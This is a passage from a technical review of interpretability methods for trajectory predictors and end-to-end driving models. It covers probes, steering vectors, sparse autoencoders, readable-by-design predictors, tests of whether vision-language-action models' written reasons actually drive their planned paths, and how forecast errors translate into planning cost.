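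The internal vectors did better than the raw input, but for the imitation policy the gain was largest for vehicles that drove straight or fitted no category, and much smaller for those that turned. Jeon and colleagues then looked at simulated collisions. Four, three and two seconds before the crash, the imitation policy's probe showed only a weak and scattered signal for vehicles near the ego vehicle. The signal became clear in the last second, when it was too late to avoid the crash. The study compared the signal before crashes with the average over whole episodes rather than with near misses, so it doesn't establish that an earlier signal would have prevented the crashes.

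A probe can also find information that the rest of the network does not use. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026) examined a driving model that passes a vector called the planning token through many layers before a planner turns it into a path. When the researchers fed the first layer's version straight to the planner, the path was off by 8.51 metres on average. A small trained converter cut the error to 3.47 metres, and a larger one that read all of the first layer's vectors cut it to 2.98 metres. With the final layer's version, the error was 2.17 metres. Much of the information was therefore already present at the first layer, but in a form the planner could not use.

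### Control vectors

A probe only reads a property from a predictor's internal vector, so researchers have to change the property inside the network to find out whether it affects the forecast. One way is to add a control vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts the internal vector from one property towards its opposite.

Taş and Wagner built their speed vector by collecting the internal vectors of slow tracks and fast tracks and subtracting one group from the other. They then used principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the main direction in a set of vectors, to reduce the differences to a single vector $v$ of 128 numbers. While the predictor runs, they add a multiple of it to the vector for each past moment:

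$$h'=h+\tau v .$$

The setting $\tau$ controls the strength, and a negative value shifts the vector towards "slow". Other vectors in the same study run from decelerating to accelerating, from left to right, and from pedestrian to vehicle.

On Waymo's data, the speed vector changed the forecast speed almost in proportion to $\tau$ within a range of plus or minus 50 per cent, with a correlation of 0.988. In one scene, a higher speed also changed the route, and the new path still followed the lanes. The extra step added about one millisecond to a forecast that took 50 milliseconds.

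The researchers also tested whether steering could correct a predictor when drivers are slower than those in its training data. They altered Waymo's validation recordings so that every agent covered half its original distance. RedMotion's minADE on these recordings was 3.27 metres. Setting a speed vector to about minus 50 per cent reduced it to 1.17 metres, and settings of minus 30 and minus 70 per cent reduced it to 1.69 and 1.81. The researchers knew how large the slowdown was, but a car in an unfamiliar city would not have that information.

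The names of the vectors are less reliable than these results suggest. The vectors for speed, acceleration and pedestrian-to-vehicle all point in nearly the same direction, between 7 and 11.5 degrees apart. Taş and Wagner expected this, because vehicles move faster than pedestrians. But adding the "vehicle" vector is then almost the same as adding the "faster" vector, so an engineer who saw the forecast change could not tell which concept the network had used. The direction vector also had odd effects. In an Argoverse 2 scene with a car turning left, the "left" vector made the car speed up in the forecast, and a strong "right" vector made it stand still. The researchers suggest that the "right" vector cancelled the left turn in the car's past motion, leaving almost no movement.

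Steering also worked much less well on Argoverse 2, where the speed vector could slow a forecast by at most 3 per cent. On Waymo's data, $\tau$ and the forecast speed were no longer closely related when the researchers built the vector from examples of moderate and high speeds instead of low and high ones.

### Why one neuron can carry several meanings

Probes and control vectors can only find properties that a researcher has chosen in advance. To find unexpected properties, an engineer might instead look at each neuron, which is a single number in an internal vector, and find the scenes in which it is highest. This often fails because a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a language-model neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming terms.

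The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed by training very small networks on artificial data. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if only a few features are present at a time. Each feature gets its own direction, a pattern across several neurons, and the directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours represented by two numbers. The same arrangement could represent three rare traffic events.

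| Event | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Car reversing | 1 | 0 |
| Bus pulling out | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cyclist swerving | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first number is −0.5 both when a bus pulls out and when a cyclist swerves, so it can't distinguish them on its own. But a later layer can recover each event by multiplying the two numbers by the matching entries in that event's row, adding the products and setting a negative sum to zero. For a swerving cyclist, this gives 1 for "cyclist" and zero for the other two events.

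This arrangement fails when events coincide. If the bus pulls out just as the cyclist swerves, the rows add up to (−1, 0), and the later layer reads each event at half strength. If all three events happen together, the sum is (0, 0) and the layer reads zero for each. Superposition therefore suits rare features, while *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. In traffic, some of the most safety-critical events are also rare.

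### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this overlap by rewriting an internal vector as a combination of a few active features from a long list. In the example above, it should rewrite (−0.5, 0.87) as "bus pulling out, strength 1". Researchers train it separately on vectors collected from the finished network. For an internal vector $x$, the usual form is

$$z=\text{TopK}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x)\bigr),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z=\sum_j z_j d_j .$$

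The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ turns $x$ into one number per feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest. The result $z$ contains the strength of each feature. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction $d_j$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the products to rebuild the vector as $\hat x$. Training minimises

$$L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 ,$$

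where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many or strong features. Neither term refers to anything a person would recognise. Researchers hope that features which rebuild the vector efficiently will also turn out to be meaningful.

Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?*, applied the method to a Wayformer they had trained on four public datasets together. The model had half the usual number of layers and half the usual vector size. They rewrote its whole latent representation as 49,152 features, with 128 active at a time. Only 26,999 of the features were ever active.

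To check how much information the autoencoder lost, the researchers fed the rebuilt scene to the decoder. The new forecast differed from the original by 26 centimetres on average, while the model's usual error against the recorded path is 135 centimetres. The 26 centimetres is a minADE measured against the original most probable path, so it would barely change if the autoencoder had swapped the probabilities of a left turn and a straight path.

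The researchers then looked at the scenes in which a given feature was most active and described what the scenes had in common. Feature 7828 seemed to stand for a slight right turn that follows the lane, and feature 21952 possibly for dense traffic with pedestrians on the pavement. Feature 23899 responded to one particular scenario, which the researchers took as a sign that the autoencoder might be memorising its data. For some features, the scenes had no clear common property.

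The scenes that most strongly activated feature 6958 all showed the target vehicle turning left. When Motzkus and colleagues raised this feature's strength in randomly chosen scenes, the forecasts shifted towards a left turn whatever the scene contained. Raising it also changed the forecasts much more than raising other features did. They see this as a security risk, because someone who found an input that activated the feature could manipulate the forecast.

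Taş and Wagner used autoencoders to refine their control vectors. They took the difference between slow and fast tracks in the autoencoder's features and converted the result back into a vector. This made the relationship between $\tau$ and speed slightly more regular, raising the correlation from 0.988 to 0.993. The best autoencoder had 128 features for a vector of 128 numbers. Versions with 256 or 512 features did slightly worse, so the larger feature sets that superposition would call for did not help here. This may be because speed is a common property that the network already represents clearly.

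### Features of end-to-end driving models

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) also used sparse autoencoders to study two end-to-end models, GTRS and iPad, on the NAVSIM benchmark. Both models score a set of candidate paths for the ego vehicle and choose the one with the highest score. GTRS has a separate output, called a head, for each part of the score, such as progress, collisions and traffic-light compliance. The heads compute their scores from a shared vector. The autoencoder expresses this vector as a combination of features, so researchers can test which features affect which head.

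They measured this by setting feature $i$ to its average value $\bar z_i$ and recording how far the score from head $h$ moved:

$$I_{h,i}=\mathbb E_z\Bigl[\bigl|f_h(z)-f_h\bigl(z^{(i\leftarrow\bar z_i)}\bigr)\bigr|\Bigr].$$

A group of features responded to a car ahead of the ego vehicle. They affected the collision heads, as one would hope, and more strongly for candidate paths that would hit that car. They also affected the traffic-light head, which Motzkus and Bernhard attribute to a correlation in the data, since a car close in front often coincides with a junction or a red light. This link would cause the model to make errors if the car ahead ran a red light. The measurement used only the ten scenes that activated each feature most, so it may not describe ordinary driving well.

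They found another problem when they removed the rear-facing camera input from iPad. None of the model's features changed, so it had apparently learned not to use the rear view.

The researchers then tried to improve GTRS by switching off three features in every scene. They chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, and features 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it.

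| Score (higher is better) | Autoencoder, unedited | Three features switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Traffic-light compliance | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

Inserting the autoencoder had lowered GTRS's overall score from 0.524, but the edited model also scored higher than the original. It drove more cautiously, with less progress and fewer collisions and road departures. That may be a good trade, but the edit didn't repair the link between the car ahead and the traffic-light score. The researchers had chosen the three features for their effect on the scores and did not say what the features represented.

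The overall score also varied with the number of features in the autoencoder, which has nothing to do with what the features mean. Among unedited autoencoders of the same type, it ranged from 0.418 to 0.552, and one of them beat the original model. Switching off three features at random would show how much of the gain came from choosing the right ones.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a simpler model that receives one front camera, the ego vehicle's past motion and a route instruction (left, straight or right). It proposes 50 paths and picks one. The researchers used an autoencoder to express the vector from which the model produces its paths in terms of 384 features, 24 of them active at a time. They grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes into four clusters. One cluster matched left turns,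 one matched right turns, and the other two matched slow and fast driving straight ahead. The most active cluster agreed with the route instruction in 98.3 per cent of scenes.

The clusters mostly recovered information that the researchers had put in, because the vector that the autoencoder rewrites starts out as a summary of two model inputs, the route instruction and the past motion. To measure how much the camera contributed, they ran the model on 9,000 images, pairing each with every combination of three instructions and two past motions. The instruction and past motion, alone or together, accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in the features. The image accounted for 14 per cent directly and another 18.5 per cent in combination with the other inputs. These shares depend on the instructions and motions the researchers chose, but they show that the image has some effect.

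Gagvani and colleagues also tested whether the features could improve the choice of path. They left the model unchanged and trained a small module to correct its scores for the 50 candidates, using the autoencoder's features as input. The average error of the chosen path, originally 1.40 metres, fell by 3.44 per cent, or about 5 centimetres. The same module with the original vector as input reduced the error by 2.74 per cent, and one with a new encoder trained for the task reduced it by 2.86 per cent. The sparse features therefore reduced the error by about one centimetre more than the original vector did. These tests were open loop, so they don't show whether the car would have driven better.

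### How far to trust the labels

In image recognition, researchers can use another AI model to describe what a feature's top scenes have in common. Motzkus and colleagues had no such model for traffic diagrams, so they labelled the features by hand, which is slow and leaves room for interpretation. Every top scene for feature 6958 shows a left turn, but the feature could represent a left-turn lane, a car that has begun to steer, or the forecast of a turn. If the forecast were wrong, the right fix would depend on which of these it was. Motzkus and colleagues write that thorough quantitative benchmarking isn't possible yet because no dataset contains correct explanations to compare with.

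Gagvani and colleagues found that a sensible label for a feature can still mislead. They compared what usually happened when each feature was active with what happened when they raised it by hand. For braking, the directions matched for 57 per cent of features, against 50 per cent by chance. For the curvature of the path, the directions matched for only 40 per cent, so raising a feature associated with sharp bends in ordinary scenes was more likely to straighten the path than to bend it further. Agreement was better for sideways movement, and the features most strongly associated with it usually had the expected effect.

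They also edited the camera images, for example by changing a green light to red or adding a pedestrian, and recorded which features responded. Raising those features by hand should make the car brake. The effect was in the expected direction in 61 per cent of cases, but the correlation between the sizes of the two effects was only 0.17. A few features did much better. Raising feature 137, for example, increased braking in all 64 scenes where it was most active.

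Tests on language models give a more basic reason for caution. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial vectors from 3,200 features they had defined, so they knew which features an autoencoder should find. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four autoencoder designs reproduced 71 per cent of the variation in the vectors. But the best design, the TopK type that Motzkus and colleagues used, recovered only 43 per cent of the true features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the features they found were the most common ones. If this holds for trajectory predictors, an autoencoder is likely to find a common feature such as "driving straight" and miss a rare one such as "cyclist swerving".

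The researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models but kept part of each one at or near its random starting values. These scored about as well as fully trained autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily the features could be described and 0.73 against 0.72 for how precisely the model's behaviour could be edited. The driving studies rely mainly on these two kinds of evidence, clear descriptions and successful edits. None of them tested a partly random autoencoder on a trajectory predictor, which would take little extra work.

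### Tracing one error to a feature

Suppose a predictor forecasts that a car will turn left, the car goes straight, and an engineer suspects that feature 6958 caused the error. Motzkus and colleagues showed that this feature can push a forecast to the left, but the error in this scene may have had a different cause.

The engineer can first check whether the feature was active. The autoencoder rebuilds the scene as a sum of terms $z_j d_j$, so a feature with strength zero contributed nothing. At most 128 features are active in any scene, so there are few to check. The engineer can then lower the feature to the strength it has in similar scenes without the error and run the decoder again. If the forecast then goes straight, and doesn't when the engineer changes other active features by a similar amount, that is fairly good evidence that the feature contributed to the error.

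Several things can still go wrong. Motzkus and colleagues note that several features may encode a left turn, so lowering one may change nothing because the others are enough. The autoencoder also leaves out part of the scene:

$$x=\sum_j z_j d_j+e .$$

If the error came from the remainder $e$, no feature can explain it. An engineer would notice this if the wrong left turn disappeared when the rebuilt scene replaced the original, before any edits.

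An edit can also work for reasons unrelated to how the network normally operates. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a study of language models, points out that different internal changes can produce the same behaviour. A steering vector that works may therefore not recreate any state the model reaches by itself. Raising a "left turn" feature on a straight motorway could put the decoder in a state that no real scene produces.

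Jeon and colleagues came closest to testing whether an internal mistake causes a bad plan. They took a surrounding vehicle $o$ and added the probe's direction for a chosen grid cell $l$ to the vehicle's internal vector $g_o$:

$$g_o'=g_o+\frac{\alpha}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}w_l^{s}.$$

Here $w_l^s$ is the set of probe weights for that cell at time $s$, $S$ is the set of future times, and $\alpha$ is the strength. In some scenes they moved the vehicle's predicted position into the ego vehicle's path, to see whether the plan would avoid it. In others they replaced a wrong prediction with the right one, to see whether the plan would recover.

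| Model | Cases tested | Of which corrected a wrong prediction | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 59 | 16 | 36 |
| Reward-trained policy | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| SMART predictor | 64 | 13 | 40 |

The plan changed in about three-fifths of cases, and in the researchers' examples it moved to a safer path or closer to the recorded one. But only 34 of the 181 cases corrected a wrong prediction, and the last column combines both kinds of test. The researchers used a probe to read the ego vehicle's plan from the network's later layers instead of letting the car drive, so a changed plan here means a changed probe reading. In some scenes the plan stayed close to the recorded path even though the prediction was wrong.

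## Predictors designed to give reasons

Researchers use probes, scene edits and sparse autoencoders to look for reasons in networks trained only for accuracy. Others build the predictor so that part of its computation represents something specific, such as a destination or a rule for avoiding collisions. An engineer can read that part directly, but it explains the forecast only if the forecast depends on it. In most of these models, information can also reach the forecast without passing through that part.

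A predictor called "explainable" isn't necessarily designed to give reasons. *Scene-Aware Explainable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses Shapley values computed after training as its explanations.

### Choosing a destination first

A goal-based predictor forecasts where an agent is heading and then how it will get there. If $g$ is a possible goal, such as one exit from a junction, the probability of a path $y$ in scene $S$ is

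$$p(y\mid S)=\sum_g p(g\mid S)\,p(y\mid g,S).$$

This helps an engineer locate an error. In the oncoming-car example, the predictor gave going straight on a probability of only 0.3, and its straight path ended 2 metres short of the car's recorded position. In a goal-based model, the low probability would come from $p(g\mid S)$ and the short path from $p(y\mid g,S)$, so the engineer would know which part to retrain. Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) write in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* that such designs let users trace how a particular assumption shapes the forecast.

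Goals explain only part of a prediction, because a neural network usually computes their probabilities. An engineer can see that the predictor assigned the highest probability to the left exit, but not whether the lane, the signal or the car's speed was responsible.

### Rules with a neural correction

*Interpretable Social Anchors for Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (Kothari, Sifringer and Alahi, 2021) presents a model whose choices people can partly interpret. The model forecasts a pedestrian's path in steps of 0.4 seconds. At each step it chooses among 15 options, called social anchors, which combine five directions with three speeds relative to the person's current motion.

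A discrete-choice model, a tool that economists and transport planners use to study decisions, gives each option $k$ a score:

$$u_k=\beta_{dir}\,dir_k+\beta_{occ}\,occ_k+\beta_{col}\,col_k+\beta_{acc}\,L_{k,acc}+\beta_{dec}\,L_{k,dec}.$$

The terms represent keeping one's direction, avoiding places near other people, avoiding people who approach head-on, and speeding up or slowing down behind a leader. Training sets the weights $\beta$. Two neural terms then add what the rules miss, $h_k$ from the person's past motion and $p_k$ from the neighbours:

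$$s_k=u_k+h_k+p_k.$$

The model turns these totals into probabilities with the formula that other predictors apply to their mode scores. The network then adds a correction $\mu_k$ to the option's displacement $a_k$, so the next position is $y^{t-1}+a_k+\mu_k$. The learned remainder can therefore change both which option is most probable and the person's predicted position.

Suppose someone ahead slows down, and the rules score slowing down at 1.0 and keeping the same speed at 0.2. The neural terms add nothing to the first score and 1.5 to the second. The totals are then 1.0 and 1.7, which give keeping speed a probability of about 0.67 and slowing down about 0.33. An engineer can see that the neural terms outweighed the rules, but not why. Kothari and colleagues show one scene in which the leader rule outweighed the neural terms and a similar one in which the reverse happened.

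The results on real pedestrian recordings suggest that the rules contribute little to average accuracy. The comparison model is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

| Model | ADE | FDE | Forecasts with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.57 m | 1.24 m | 5.5% |
| LSTM, scene rotated at every step | 0.62 m | 1.32 m | 4.5% |
| Social anchors | 0.62 m | 1.32 m | 4.2% |

The rules require the scene to be rotated so that the pedestrian always faces the same way. Rotation alone raised the LSTM's error to exactly that of the social anchors, so the extra 5 centimetres of error seem to come from the rotation rather than the rules. The gap was wider when each model could make three forecasts, with an error of 0.58 metres for the social anchors and 0.49 metres for a network trained with the closest-mode rule.

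Kothari and colleagues didn't report the accuracy of the rules without the neural terms, so we can't tell exactly how much of the accuracy comes from those terms. The rotated LSTM reaches the same accuracy without any rules. The rules may still decide individual steps, and they may account for the slightly lower collision rate. But the neural terms also receive the neighbours' positions, so they could learn part of collision avoidance. The weight on the collision rule would then understate how much avoiding others affected the prediction.

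### Who gives way, and by how much

Remy and colleagues built a model around responsibility, which they define as how far an agent departs from what it wants to do in order to keep everyone safe. Each agent $i$ has a desired acceleration $u_i^{des}$ and a weight $\gamma_i$. Leaving out some smaller terms, the model finds the accelerations that minimise

$$\sum_i \gamma_i\,\lVert u_i-u_i^{des}\rVert^2$$

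while satisfying a safety condition for every pair of agents. The condition limits how quickly two agents may approach a collision. A large weight makes it costly for an agent to depart from its wishes, so the agent with the smaller weight does more of the giving way.

Suppose two cars must reduce their acceleration by a combined 3 m/s² to stay apart. If car A has a weight of 0.8 and car B a weight of 0.2, the optimal solution is for A to give up 0.6 m/s² and B to give up 2.4 m/s².

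No dataset records responsibility, so the researchers trained the network indirectly. The network outputs responsibility weights, the optimisation turns them into accelerations, and training reduces the difference between those accelerations and the ones the drivers chose. The network can affect the forecast only through the weights, so this design is stricter than the social anchors.

On artificial data with known weights, the model recovered the two equally likely ways of sharing responsibility between two agents. The researchers then used five minutes of drone recordings from one intersection, where they could check the weights only by forecasting paths one second ahead and comparing them with the recording. A forecast counts as a miss if its largest error exceeds 1 metre.

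| Version | ADE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, predicting accelerations directly | 0.140 m | 1.3% |
| Weights forced to sum to one | 0.178 m | 10.1% |
| Weights limited to between −1 and 1 | 0.209 m | 8.8% |
| Weights without limits | 0.221 m | 9.3% |
| Every driver follows their own wishes | 0.406 m | 49.3% |

The two responsibility models with the lowest average errors, 0.178 and 0.185 metres, gave every driver the same weight in every scene. Most of the recorded cars drove at a nearly constant speed, so equal weights fitted well on average, but they don't explain who gave way.

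The version with weights between −1 and 1 gave more sensible answers in the one case the researchers describe in detail. A green car reached the intersection after a red one, and the green car's responsibility grew as it approached, as the researchers expected. The method assumes that every driver wants to reach 10 metres per second, so a driver who prefers to go more slowly could appear to be giving way.

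Remy and colleagues stress that they did not set out to build a better forecaster, so the loss of accuracy should count less against their work than it would against a predictor meant for a car. The loss is still large. The average error was 27 to 58 per cent higher than with direct prediction, and the miss rate was about seven times as high.

### Selecting the moments that count

*CogSig-Mamba* (2026), a preprint, describes a predictor that selects which parts of an agent's history to use. It divides five seconds of history into five one-second windows and summarises each window's motion, neighbours, map and events, such as braking. A small network scores the windows. The three with the highest scores get weights that add up to 1, and the other two get zero. The decoder draws almost entirely on the three selected windows when it produces a path.

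To test these selections, the researchers set one window's features to zero, reran the model and measured how far the forecast's endpoint moved. They did this for all 24,988 validation scenes in Argoverse 2.

| Window | Average weight | Average movement of the endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 s | 0.001 | 0.48 m |
| 1–2 s | 0.017 | 0.46 m |
| 2–3 s | 0.173 | 1.80 m |
| 3–4 s | 0.493 | 8.24 m |
| 4–5 s | 0.316 | 3.61 m |

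Removing a selected window moved the endpoint by 4.55 metres on average, while removing an unselected one moved it by 0.46 metres. This test, which is more than most explanations receive, shows that the selected windows affect the model's prediction.

The test doesn't show that the unselected windows have no effect on the forecast, because it zeroes only the window features. The decoder also receives a summary of the whole five-second history from the model's encoder, and information from an early window can still reach the forecast through that summary. The preprint's claim that the model provably ignores two of the five windows is therefore too strong.

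The selection also reveals little about a particular scene, because the model almost always drops the two earliest windows. And a window is a coarse reason. In one example, the model's explanation for a predicted stop is a window that showed braking with 23 agents nearby. Removing that window removes both the braking and the nearby agents, so the test can't show which mattered.

An explanation can pass the test even when the forecast is poor. In a scene with a car driving straight at 19.4 metres per second, removing the most heavily weighted window moved the predicted endpoint by 25.3 metres, but the original forecast was already 9.2 metres off.

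The model's minADE was 0.908 metres, compared with 0.718 for QCNet, a conventional predictor with about two and a half times as many parameters. It missed the true endpoint by more than 2 metres in 31.1 per cent of scenes, against 15.7 per cent for QCNet. The researchers attribute the gap to making the forecast depend on a few windows, but minADE rose to 0.952 metres when they removed the window selection. Results varied by about 0.03 metres between training runs, so that rise may be partly noise, but the comparison gives no evidence that selecting windows made the model less accurate.

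### Explanations in words

Language models could give reasons in words that people can read directly. Liao, Kong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo in *CoT-Drive* to describe traffic scenes in four steps, covering the general situation, the interactions between agents, the risk of a collision and the likely next manoeuvre. Asking a model to work through such steps is called chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 Turbo is too slow and costly to run for every forecast, so the researchers trained a much smaller language model to write similar descriptions. A second network turns the text into numbers, which the predictor combines with the agents' tracks.

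The text improved the forecasts. On the ApolloScape dataset, the average error across road users, weighted toward pedestrians, was 1.096 metres, compared with 1.154 for the best competing model and 1.187 when GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training descriptions without the steps.

These gains show that the text contains useful information, but not that its stated reasons determine the forecast. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote out future coordinates in its last step, so some of the benefit may come from that forecast rather than from the reasoning. The predictor also receives the tracks directly. Liao and colleagues scored the small model's text by its similarity to GPT-4 Turbo's, which measures how well one model imitates another's explanations. To test whether the explanations are faithful, one could change "the car ahead is braking" to "the car ahead is accelerating" and see whether the forecast changes.

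Researchers have run that kind of check on models that plan the ego vehicle's own path. Vision-language-action models take camera images, write text about the scene and then produce a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents NVIDIA's model of this type. Before planning the next six seconds, the model writes a short "chain of causation", such as a decision to slow down and the pedestrian who caused it.

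Human annotators wrote some of the reasons NVIDIA used for training. They first watched the two seconds before a decision and listed what might have influenced it. They saw what the driver did only after making the list, and then wrote a sentence linking the decision to items on it. This order kept them from citing something that had not yet happened. Language models such as GPT-5 labelled most of the data in a similar way.

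The company reports that Alpamayo's planning was up to 12 per cent more accurate in difficult cases than that of a version that produced only a path, with 35 per cent fewer road departures in closed-loop simulation. The path doesn't have to follow from the written reason, because the part of Alpamayo that generates it also attends to the images and the vehicle's past motion, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) assumes that the reasoning is "correctly reflected" in the path.

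### Whether the words steer the car

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye*, tested this assumption on models they trained with about 50,000 nuPlan samples. They removed one source of information at a time and scored the driving in simulation. The text input was the vehicle's current state, its past motion and the navigation goal.

| Model | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|
| Writes reasons, has all inputs | 92.38 |
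| Writes no reasons | 92.60 |
| Writes no reasons and has no camera images | 92.54 |
| Writes reasons, lacks the text input | 79.19 |
| Writes reasons, but researchers replaced the decision with a contradictory one | 92.17 |

Neither the written reasons nor the camera images made much difference. When the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the vehicle's past motion, the model reversed its planned turn, but its text still gave reasons for the original direction in every case they inspected. The simulated scenes may have been easy to drive by continuing the vehicle's past motion, so that even a model that used its reasons would gain little from them. That does not explain as well why the text contradicted the planned turn.

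Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four published models, including Alpamayo-R1 and the newer Alpamayo-1.5. They edited the model's written reason, kept everything else the same and measured how far the path moved. Because any change of wording can move the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

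$$\Delta_T=d_T-d_{\text{paraphrase}},$$

where $d_T$ is the average distance between the paths before and after edit $T$. The table gives $\Delta_T$ in metres for three of the models on 349 real driving events. The last row is the total movement when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Edit | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the reason | 0.667 | 0.219 | 0.005 |
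| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.440 | 0.027 | 0.098 |
| Use a decision from another scene | 0.112 | 0.070 | 0.475 |
| Rewrite the decision | 0.261 | 0.483 | 0.639 |
| Negate the decision | 0.037 | 0.101 | 0.600 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA reacted more to losing its text than to most changes in the text's meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to meaning. Its largest response, an average path change of 0.64 metres, was only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras, but it is not trivial, since a car may move sideways by only a metre or so to steer around a stopped truck. Deleting the explanation moved Alpamayo-1.5's path no more than rewording it did, so the model would have driven almost the same way without it, even though a contradictory explanation could pull it off course.

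Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' paths matched their text. When Alpamayo-1.5's text described a move left or right, its path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. This may be partly a flaw in the measure, because a car can move right around an obstacle on a road that bends left. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 66 of 74 scenes, but changing the meaning of its text barely moved the path. The text therefore did not cause the manoeuvre, and the two presumably matched because they came from the same inputs.

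In another test, the researchers erased from the images the object that a model had named as its reason. The new text never mentioned the missing object, which is encouraging, but the new path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its text from "nudge right" to "nudge left" but kept roughly the same path.

Training may be able to strengthen the link between a model's reasons and its actions. According to Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo R1 and 1.5 share a design, but only 1.5 had reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good outputs. NVIDIA used this stage partly to reward agreement between reasons and actions, and reports a 37 per cent improvement in that agreement. When the researchers negated the decision, 1.5's path moved about six times as far as R1's. Even so, 1.5 followed its stated direction no more often than R1, which did so in 59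 of 121 scenes.

### The price of readable structure

*CogSig-Mamba* makes the most direct case for accepting a loss of accuracy, arguing that being able to trace a failure justifies 20 centimetres of extra average error. The miss rate also doubles, which the average error does not show. Kothari and colleagues and Liao and colleagues hold the opposite view, that a predictor can give reasons without becoming less accurate.

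| Model | Error with readable part | Error of comparison model | Can the network bypass the readable part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social anchors | 0.62 m | 0.57 m | Yes, through the neural terms and corrections |
| Responsibility model | 0.178–0.221 m | 0.140 m | No |
| CogSig-Mamba | 0.908 m | 0.718 m | Yes, through the history summary |
| CoT-Drive | 1.096 m | 1.154 m | Yes, through the tracks |

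The datasets and forecast lengths differ, so only the two errors within a row are comparable. The models that lost little or no accuracy all had a bypass, and so did the driving models that write reasons. Their results show that adding a readable part to a predictor can cause little loss of accuracy, but not that the predictor can rely on that part with as little loss. The one design without a bypass had the largest relative increase in error, though a better estimate of what each driver wants might reduce it.

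Two experiments would help test whether the readable parts of these models can predict accurately without the rest. One is to run Kothari and colleagues' model with its neural terms set to zero, and the other is to retrain the CogSig-Mamba decoder without the summary of the full history. If accuracy held up, there would be more reason to trust the readable parts.

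## How a wrong forecast becomes a wrong manoeuvre

The planner must choose a path for the ego vehicle even when no one can explain the forecasts it receives. The harm from a wrong forecast depends on the planner and the scene as well as the size of the error.

### Choosing a plan by expected cost

Bouzidi and colleagues write planning as an optimisation problem, in which the planner looks for the steering and acceleration commands with the lowest total cost. The cost typically rises with slow progress, jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) and closeness to other agents' forecast positions.

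When a predictor offers several modes, the planner can weight the cost in each mode by its probability $w_k$. If $C(u,k)$ is the cost of plan $u$ when mode $k$ comes true, the planner chooses

$$u^*=\arg\min_u\sum_k w_k\,C(u,k).$$

Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb and the planner has two options, with costs in arbitrary units.

| Plan | Pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian stays |
|---|---|---|
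| Keep speed | 100 | 0 |
| Brake | 2 | 2 |

If the pedestrian steps out with probability $p$, the expected penalty is $100p$ for keeping speed and 2 for braking, so the planner should brake whenever $p$ is above 0.02.

Now suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.01 when the true figure is 0.10. The planner keeps its speed because it calculates an expected cost of 1 for doing so, compared with 2 for braking. The true expected cost of keeping its speed is 10, so the regret, the extra cost compared with braking, is 8. In another scene the predictor gives 0.60 and the true figure is 0.90. The planner brakes, as it would have done with the correct figure, so the regret is 0 even though the error in the probability is larger, at 0.30 compared with 0.09.

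Negative log-likelihood also ranks the first forecast above the second, although the second is better for the planner. Averaged over many such scenes, the first scores 0.14 worse than a perfect forecast and the second 0.23 worse.

With these costs, understating the risk can add up to 98 to the total cost, and overstating it can add at most 2. The imbalance depends on the scene. If another car is following closely, braking might have a cost of 20 instead of 2, and the planner should hold the car's speed until the probability reaches 0.2.

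The mistake may not show in a single recording. If the true probability that the pedestrian leaves the pavement is 0.10, the pedestrian stays on it in nine recordings out of ten, and keeping speed looks like the better choice in those. In the tenth, the same decision has a regret of 98 in hindsight.

Many planners use only the most probable mode, an approach that Bouzidi and colleagues say is popular because it is simple and takes little computation. Such a planner brakes for the pedestrian only when the probability exceeds 0.5. At a probability of 0.10, it would keep its speed and incur the same regret of 8, even with a perfect forecast.

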